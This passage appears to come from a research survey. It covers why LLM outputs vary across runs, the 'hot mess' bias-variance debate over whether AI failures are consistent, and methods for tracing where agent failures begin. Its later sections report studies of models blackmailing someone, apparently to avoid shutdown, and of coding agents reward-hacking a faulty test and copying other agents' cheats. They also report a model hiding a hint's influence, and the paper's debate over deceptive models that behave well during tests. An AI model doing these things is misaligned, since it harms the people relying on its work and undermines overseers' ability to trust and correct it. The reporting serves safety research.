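Reasoning models are especially likely to give different answers to identical requests because they write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested two small reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points. For a given question, the length of the reasoning models' answers had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens, compared with about 210 or less for the ordinary models.

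The 9-point figure comes from a very short test. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Many of the differing answers must therefore have been scored the same, or the gains and losses cancelled out. The effect may hardly show in average scores on a long test, but anyone trying to reproduce a particular failure will notice it constantly.

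Batching can also change the answer when the program samples its tokens, even with a fixed seed. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities and found that batching noticeably shifts those between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. Suppose the first token in the list has a probability of 0.67 and the random draw is 0.665. The program picks that token, but if rounding lowers its probability to 0.66, the same draw picks the next one.

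### What repeatable answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest way to divide the work. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

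The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, and only one needed a deterministic answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

Their alternative is to generate text the fast way, recompute the tokens in groups of a fixed size, and discard everything after the first mismatch. Only requests that need a repeatable answer are checked, and in the same 11-request test the server produced 911 tokens a second. Chu and colleagues check only the steps where the top two scores are close. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking 18.6% of steps was enough to make every tested answer repeatable. The method saves least on the reasoning model, where the problem is worst, because that model needed checks at 49.5% of steps.

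Other remedies keep the standard kernels but always give them inputs of the same shape. Zhao and colleagues' system processes each prompt by itself, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues instead fixed the values that determine which kernel the server uses. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. However, with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, it could take over four times as long.

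Developers have a reason beyond reproducibility to remove this variation. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it generated, and small numerical differences between the calculations used to generate the text and those used to learn from it can make training collapse.

A server's deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. A server can split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request, and either can change the order of the additions. Qin, Du and colleagues tested these conditions, along with batch size, in *Vosti* (2026). On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the deterministic modes of SGLang and another popular server, vLLM, gave mismatched scores in every category of test. Most mismatches of this kind would not change a token, but they show that the servers had not fixed every hidden condition. Qin and colleagues built a server and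 used formal proofs to verify that a request's scores don't depend on these conditions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Testers can also wrongly conclude that batching has no effect if they happen to test only one text length. In one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed about 54% of steps when the texts were 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. At 512 tokens, it disturbed none at any batch size they tried.

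### Serving faults that looked like erratic quality

Hidden serving conditions can do more than break ties. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On 25 August, a configuration error on one type of hardware began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. At about the same time, a change to the token-selection code exposed a compiler bug. To save time, that code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the method returned completely wrong results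 for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Batch size was again one of the hidden conditions, but this time the code could exclude the most probable token even when no other token was nearly as probable.

Engineers often find a fault by matching the date of the complaints to the date of a change. That failed here because the underlying fault was already more than three weeks old when complaints jumped on 29 August. The only new change that day was a routine adjustment to how the system spread requests among servers, which sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

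Comparing users didn't help much either, because the symptoms and their frequency varied by platform. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, while other users saw nothing unusual. Fixing one fault didn't end the complaints, because the others continued. Anthropic rolled back the configuration error on 2 September but did not correct the routing until 4 September. To the people reading the reports, the combined faults "looked like random, inconsistent degradation".

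Other problems were specific to Anthropic's methods. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the original problem.

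This is Anthropic's own account, and part of it is uncertain. The engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. But for the faults they confirmed, the apparent randomness came from a few specific causes that nobody had yet separated. Anthropic's remedies included continuous quality tests on the live systems, which would make it easier to catch a fault that affects only some servers.

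### What a repeatable answer leaves unexplained

A deterministic server can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues define determinism as producing identical outputs from identical requests, and they state that the outputs need not be right.

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model to widen the gap between its top two token scores, whichever token was ahead. The share of its answers that changed with the batch was 38.1%, down from 53.8% for the same model after ordinary training, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

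Making the arithmetic deterministic also doesn't explain why two answers were nearly tied. If rounding did cause the split between the two Django runs, a deterministic server would always produce the same one of them, possibly the one that failed. The two plans would still have almost equal scores because of the model's weights and the prompt, and a slightly different wording of the task could lead the model to choose the other plan.

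Agents also vary for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as changes to a web page or database between runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed does not prevent these changes. To repeat an agent's run exactly, an investigator also has to record what its tools returned and replay those results.

Repeatability lets an investigator replay a failed run with one thing changed and trust the result. On an ordinary server, any difference in the outcome could be due to another user's request arriving at the same moment.

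## Do models fail inconsistently or in a consistent direction?

When a model is given the same request many times, its failed runs may all contain the same mistake, or each may go wrong differently. The difference matters for safety because many warnings about advanced AI concern misalignment, in which a capable system pursues an aim its developers did not intend. Such a system would keep failing in the same direction. If the failures vary from run to run instead, the danger is more like that of industrial accidents.

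### A survey of hot messes

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in an essay that the usual story of misalignment assumes, without saying so, that a very powerful AI would stick to one goal through a long series of actions. In a well-known thought experiment, such an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and overthrows governments in order to build more factories. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that intelligence makes agents this single-minded. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are inconsistent and often undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal, and a small change to the prompt or the random seed can change what they do. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

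To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards PhDs. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked everything by intelligence, and six others ranked everything by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and partly as how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

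This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. People ranked intelligence fairly consistently but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. They may also find a crow's goals harder to grasp than a sea anemone's and mistake purposeful behaviour for confusion. For organisations, the choice of which ones to rank could have produced the result. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, so among famous institutions the two qualities may look opposed even if they are unrelated in general.

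Critics also replied that the theory would not be reassuring even if it were true. People are probably less consistent than amoebas, but they are so much more powerful that they kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. Sohl-Dickstein had partly allowed for this by treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

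### Splitting an error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein suggested a way to replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, developed it in *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

Suppose a model answers one question many times. Its average answer may lie some distance from the correct one, and its individual answers scatter around that average. The squared distance between the average and the correct answer is the squared bias. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Together they make up the total error:

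error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and looked at how its answers varied from run to run.

For a multiple-choice question, each answer becomes a list of numbers, one per option, so choosing the second of four options is (0, 1, 0, 0). If y is the correct answer, f the answer in one run, f̄ the average over all runs, and E means "average over runs", then

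E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

If the first of a question's four options is correct, y is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks the second option is wrong by 1 in two places, so its error is 1² + 1² = 2. Its answer never changes, so the variance is 0 and the whole error is bias.

Another model is right half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the three wrong options. Each wrong answer has an error of 2 and each right answer has an error of 0, so the average error is 1. The average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), and the squared bias is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 0.33. The variance is the remaining 0.67.

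Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. For a set of questions, the researchers added up the variances and the errors separately before dividing. A value of 0 means every error is the same in every run, and a value near 1 means the errors almost cancel out when averaged. For the main multiple-choice results, they used a related formula with logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave the same general patterns.

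### The tests

The researchers studied the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. These were among the leading models in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best current models. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the prompt included worked examples, and each model answered three times with each of ten random selections of them. The three commercial models could also express doubt by giving a probability for each option instead of a single letter.

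For programming, the researchers used 500 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, and recorded which of each task's automatic tests passed in each run. A test that passes in 20 of 30 runs has an error of 0.33, a squared bias of 0.11 and a variance of 0.22, so its error-incoherence is 0.67, the same as its pass rate. If a test fails in all 30 runs, the formula counts the error as pure bias, even if the model broke the code in 30 different ways. By this measure, a model can therefore fail a test consistently while making different mistakes in each run.

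Researchers asked models safety questions about topics such as being shut down or having their goals changed. When the questions offered options, the researchers treated the safe answer as correct. Without options, no single answer was correct, so they could not measure bias. They instead converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured only how widely the vectors spread.

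For the last test, the researchers trained small transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights. The models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model trained on 20,000 of the optimiser's paths and then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The researchers treated the lowest point as the correct answer and measured how far the final positions were from it and how much they scattered.

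### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The clearest finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning on average. It was also higher on SWE-bench tasks where the agent took more actions, and it rose in the small transformers as the steps accumulated. The multiple-choice safety questions provide weaker support because the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

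Models reason for longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong, so difficulty might explain the pattern. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, thought the result was obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but there is no reason to expect models to pursue a wrong aim more often.

Error-incoherence rises when harder questions produce divided answers, but more mistakes alone do not necessarily raise it. A model that picks the same wrong option more often makes more errors, but more consistent ones. Suppose a model always gets nine of ten easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Its error-incoherence on that set is 0. If it gets each of ten hard questions right half the time and spreads its other answers evenly among the wrong options, its error-incoherence on that set is 0.67.

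To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the 30 runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why errors are more scattered when reasoning is long. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly reach only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach more. The scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiment does not rule this out, so it shows that long reasoning accompanies scattered errors, but not that it causes them.

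A separate experiment suggests that extra reasoning does not itself increase error-incoherence. Companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may write before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between the short and long halves of the runs. An unusually long run may be one in which the model has run into difficulty. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to correct itself, but they could not check this because the companies do not disclose how the budgets work. In the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning they could read, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared, as a rough sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent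 use went with higher error-incoherence.

### Larger models

It is less clear whether larger models fail more consistently. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with model size in every group. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as models grew, so errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so errors became less consistent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Two other open model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions did not become less consistent with size.

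Among the small transformers, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM (2026), objected to the paper's statement that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. A reply from the paper's side was that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence, the small transformers and the 2023 survey, and that only the language models give mixed results.

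The objection fits the evidence better, because the survey measured people's opinions and the small transformers performed only one artificial task. The tests on real language models are the most relevant, and their results are mixed. The reply's other conclusion, that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors more consistent, is better supported. Reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

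### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, which means running the same model several times and averaging the answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and compared averages of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as expected for independent runs, while the bias hardly changed.

In the worked example, the second model has a squared bias of 0.33 and a variance of 0.67. Averaging four of its answers cuts the variance to 0.17, which halves the total error to 0.5 and lowers error-incoherence to 0.33. With 32 answers, the variance is 0.02 and error-incoherence is 0.06. The squared bias stays at 0.33 because the average still gives half its weight to wrong options. But the correct option has the largest share, so a user who picks the most common answer will nearly always be right. Repetition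 doesn't help with the first model, which always picks the same wrong option.

Ensembling is harder for agents that act in the world. An agent that has deleted a database or sent a message cannot undo the action and average over several alternatives. Each step therefore starts from the results of earlier ones, and small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. The researchers expect other methods of catching and correcting errors to reduce scatter too, but they tested only ensembling.

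### The dispute over the measure

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In their blog post on the paper, they imagine an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics on LessWrong mainly objected to basing this forecast on the measurements.

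RobertM's first complaint was that error-incoherence can be high even when the total error is tiny. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it could still pursue goals against people's interests. The reply from the paper's side was that such a model would still be much less worrying, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

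The formula does not support that reply. Suppose a model answering a four-option question picks the first option, which is correct, in 99% of runs and the second in the rest. Its average answer is (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0), its error is 0.02, and its squared bias is only 0.0002, so its error-incoherence is 0.99 even though all its failures are identical. When a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence equals the share of runs in which it is right. A rare failure therefore counts as inconsistent even when it always takes the same form.

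RobertM also argued that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from bias caused by a wrong aim. The smallest transformers ended up far from the lowest point because they could not follow the optimiser's path, and nothing suggests they were aiming elsewhere. A defender of the paper found this distinction confusing and defended the use of toy systems because trends in small models have often held for large ones. David Johnston, also defending the paper in the comments, argued that the faster fall in bias is evidence that models learn the right target early, and that critics should debate how strong this evidence is.

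Johnston's point is fair, but it concerns models that learned from correct examples of a single, perfectly specified goal. In the tests on language models, bias is not a sign of a wrong goal either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a fact wrong.

The paper also makes a more abstract argument about dynamical systems, which are systems whose state at each step follows from the previous one. Language models are such systems, and they become optimisers only through training. Hägele and colleagues write that among all dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero", which roughly means that someone who picked a system at random would never find one. RobertM quoted an answer from Claude, Anthropic's own model, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Language models do this very well because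 developers train them to, rather than picking them at random. The reply was that this is the point, since any useful property takes hard work to train. If so, the argument doesn't show which properties are easier to train. Companies work hard both on making models pursue goals reliably and on giving them the right goals, and only experiments can show which lags behind.

The last major objection, from RobertM, is that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue something else later. The reply was that the measure easily covers deception, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted and so have high bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its hidden aim. If it behaves well throughout the tests, the results will include only its ordinary mistakes, which may well be scattered.

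Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. A failure that happens in 1% of runs has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. The researchers found that 30 runs gave stable averages over a whole test but not necessarily for individual questions.

### Concessions and revisions

Some of the disagreement was about the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent that is confused or works against itself. The paper's measure covers only whether a model's errors are the same from one run to the next. In the comments under RobertM's post, someone on the paper's side agreed that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The commenter said people might also take coherence to mean that a model makes few errors, or that the errors within a single run resemble one another, neither of which the paper had studied. The commenter also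 agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues then revised both texts. The conference abstract had said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, and the revised abstract says that their failures become more incoherent. The blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and lists the limits of the method. Measuring bias requires a known correct answer, so the method reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. One author apologised for the original blog post, saying that the team had written it much more hastily than the paper.

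RobertM made corrections too. After Johnston pointed out an error, RobertM withdrew a claim that coherence had increased with size in almost every experiment.

The revised abstract keeps the main forecast, suggesting that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The researchers make an important exception for models that are rewarded for the wrong thing in training. A capable model may learn to pursue that thing well, and its errors will then be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues believe this hardly affected their tests, because the tasks had clear correct answers. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well that its developers did not intend.

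### Scatter with causes behind it

High variance shows only that answers differ between runs, not that the differences are pure chance. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate why errors become less consistent as runs get longer.

The small transformers are the clearest example of scatter with a known cause. They always chose the most likely token, so sampling did not affect their results. Their final positions varied because they started from different points. Running a model again from the same point would give the same final position, apart from possible rounding differences, but the formula still counts the spread as variance.

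The choice of worked examples in the prompt was another known source of variation in the multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly with one selection of examples and always picks the second option, which is wrong, with another. If each selection appears in half the runs, the average answer is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). The error is 1, half of it bias and half variance, so error-incoherence is 0.5. An investigator who recorded the selections and analysed them separately would find no error with the first and a constant error with the second. With no variance left, error-incoherence would be 0, even though the model and its answers had not changed.

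The same applies to the earlier example of an agent whose failures depend on a combination of two unrecorded conditions. Error-incoherence therefore partly reflects what the investigator has not controlled, and a high value may be a reason to look for causes.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to tell apart three reasons an agent may fail. The agent may read an important fact early in a long task but no longer use it when it makes a decision. It may never look the fact up, even though one search would have found it. Or it may have all the facts in view and still weigh them wrongly. The post suggests replaying failed runs with one change. If repeating the fact just before the decision prevents the failure, the first explanation is probably right. If prompting the agent to seek more information prevents it, the second probably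 is. Failures that survive both changes would point to the third. The post predicts that the first kind accounts for most of the scatter in long runs, but it does not test this.

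## What do repeated runs show about where failures begin?

Suppose an agent passes a task in half of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum for a pass-or-fail result. Suppose the transcripts also show that half the runs read a configuration file early on. Those runs pass 95% of the time, and the others pass 5% of the time. Each group's pass rate is 0.45 from the overall average, so the difference between the groups accounts for 0.45² = 0.2025 of the variance, or 81%. The remaining 0.0475 is variance within the groups.

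The same split works for any early choice X and any outcome Y:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term on the right measures how far apart the group averages are, and the last is the average scatter within a group.

The split does not prove that reading the file made the runs pass. An agent that starts with a careful plan might both read the file and test its work, and the testing might be what made the runs pass. The split also does not explain why the agent read the file in only half its runs, which could be due to a random draw between two nearly tied tokens. Chance alone can also produce such a split. With six runs and 100 unrelated yes-or-no details, about three of the details would match the results perfectly.

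### Restarting a run from the middle

An investigator can look for the decisive step more directly by keeping the first part of a run, generating the rest many times and counting how often it passes. Let p_t be the pass rate when the first t steps stay fixed. It starts at the overall pass rate, p_0, and ends at 1 or 0, because a finished run has either passed or failed. Averaged over many runs, the squared changes along the way add up to the whole variance:

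p_0(1 − p_0) = Σ_t E[(p_t − p_{t−1})²]

In the example, the step that determines whether the agent reads the file moves the pass rate from 0.5 to either 0.95 or 0.05. That jump contributes 0.2025 of the total variance of 0.25, and the other steps contribute the rest. A run with one turning point has one large jump, while a run that goes wrong gradually has many small ones.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. At every token of an answer, they swapped in each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from it. One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the start of the answer most often ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on almost every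 continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967.

The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Sudden changes of this kind appeared in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions and about 30% of mathematics problems, but in none of the coin-flip puzzles. Some happened at tokens that look harmless, such as an opening bracket. The method finds where an answer was settled, but not why the competing tokens had similar probabilities. It also used about a million tokens for each answer.

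In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole sentences of reasoning. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail somebody, apparently to avoid being shut down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. When they removed an idea, it often came back later in different words, so they kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the run.

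Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more effect. A reason that appears in a transcript may therefore have little influence on what the model does.

Handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning also had little effect. Replacements that the model might have written had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Investigators who edit a transcript by hand can therefore wrongly conclude that a step doesn't matter.

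Some outcomes have no single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied growing portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted runs.

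### Drift and first mistakes in agents' runs

Restarting an agent from many points takes a lot of computation, because each continuation may take dozens of steps. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, instead compared complete runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that involve tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Each of 22 models from 11 families had attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs, 65% failed all three times, 12.5% passed all three, and the remaining 515 had mixed results. Lee compared the passes and failures within each mixed pair, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain why some runs passed and others failed.

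For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, its adherence is 3/5 = 0.6.

Adherence to the usual tools was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs, which Lee translates into a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The effect is modest, and in 40% of the mixed pairings the successful runs were no closer to the usual tools. The difference was not statistically significant during the first half of a run. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was about 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift off course.

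The causal claim assumes that the randomness behind each run is unrelated to whether the run was going to succeed anyway. That is plausible for the random draws themselves, and Lee notes in support that runs starting with a less common tool passed 51% of the time, about as often as the rest. But Lee measures the choice of tools, which depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. If an agent misreads a file and then tries one odd tool after another, the misreading causes both the failure and the unusual calls. A gap that appears only late in a run would also fit that explanation.

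Lee acknowledges that an unrecorded factor could cause both, and proposes testing this by restarting runs three-quarters of the way through and pushing some of them back towards the usual tools. Lee also estimates, without having run a trial, that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that restarted runs would stick to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. But a restart is another draw from the same model, and the mixed pairings pass about 49% of the time overall, so an ordinary restart might bring only about half the estimated gain.

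Lee's measure also uses only the names of the tools, so it cannot detect an agent opening the wrong file with the right tool. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science and mark the first mistake. A third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers defined a mistake as an action or decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from a solution.

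In 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in anything it wrote later. Results differed greatly by type of task. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because they could see from failing tests that something was wrong. Agents operating a computer usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

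Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error leading to the next, but differences between runs could produce the same pattern. If nine runs in ten contained no mistakes, and each step in the tenth had a 50% chance of being wrong, then 2.6% of steps after a correct step would be wrong, compared with 50% of steps after a wrong one, even though no step affected any other. Lee's calculation compares calls within the same run, so it is less vulnerable to this problem.

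About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, so gradual failure is common, but so are failures that an investigator can trace to one step. Finding that step is hard for models too. When six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to find the first mistake, the best picked the right step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the marked transcripts did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at terminal tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Transcripts therefore contain usable signs of how a run will be scored, even when large general-purpose models miss them.

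One such sign is that an agent describes a problem and carries on without resolving it. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, had a language model look for this in 44 runs by a small open model. It flagged 16 runs, of which 94% failed, compared with 46% of the others. But counting words such as "but" and "however" separated failures from successes about as well. The first flag typically came 84% of the way through a run, too late to show where the failure began. With a different model the gap shrank to 20 points, which could easily be chance.

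### Testing whether a cause recurs

A plausible explanation of one failed run may not apply to any other. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains a failure and tests the explanation on new tasks. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving the report, the system might build a database task that also requires a saved file. The agent then attempts the new task, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs.

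Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software, and sorted 961 of them in two ways. A conventional scheme with eight categories put 264 failures under "incomplete work". Grouping by cause spread those 264 across 163 groups, separating, for example, agents that planned an action but didn't take it from agents that finished the work but never delivered the file. In total, the 961 failures formed 505 groups by cause, the largest with 11 failures. Two people who checked a sample accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

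The groups average fewer than two failures each, so they are a long list of particular causes rather than a short theory. The number of groups also depends on the grouping rule. Without a rule that kept each group tight, the 961 failures fell into 23 groups, one of which contained 650 of them.

The tests on new tasks are stronger evidence because they could show that an explanation was wrong. The system tested 119 explanations. In 48 cases, the error never recurred on the new tasks. In 20, it recurred in at least two-thirds of them, with at least three tried. The other 51 had weak or insufficient results. An error that doesn't recur may have depended on a detail of the original task, or the explanation may have been wrong. A convincing explanation of a single transcript therefore often doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

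### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent sometimes fails because of another agent's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and instructions not to write code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

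Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. This 90-point difference matches the one in the configuration-file example, so in an equal mix of the two groups, the content of the record would account for about 81% of the variance in cheating. An investigator who had only the final submissions from this mix would see a model that cheats about half the time for no apparent reason.

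In the teams' first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced even these first cheats to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

Other experiments kept the cheat in the record identical and changed only the text about it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Permission therefore matters, but it isn't the whole explanation, since most agents still copied the cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents with a cheat in their record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a working method from the record.

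The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of the others. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The choice of model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

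### Are there three kinds of inconsistent failure?

The proposal to divide inconsistent failures into lost context, failure to check and wrong values also implies that lost context should become more common as runs get longer, while the other two stay roughly level. This has not been tested. If lost context and failure to check do cause most failures, developers should train agents on tasks where a crucial warning appears thousands of words before the decision, or where the agent has to search for it.

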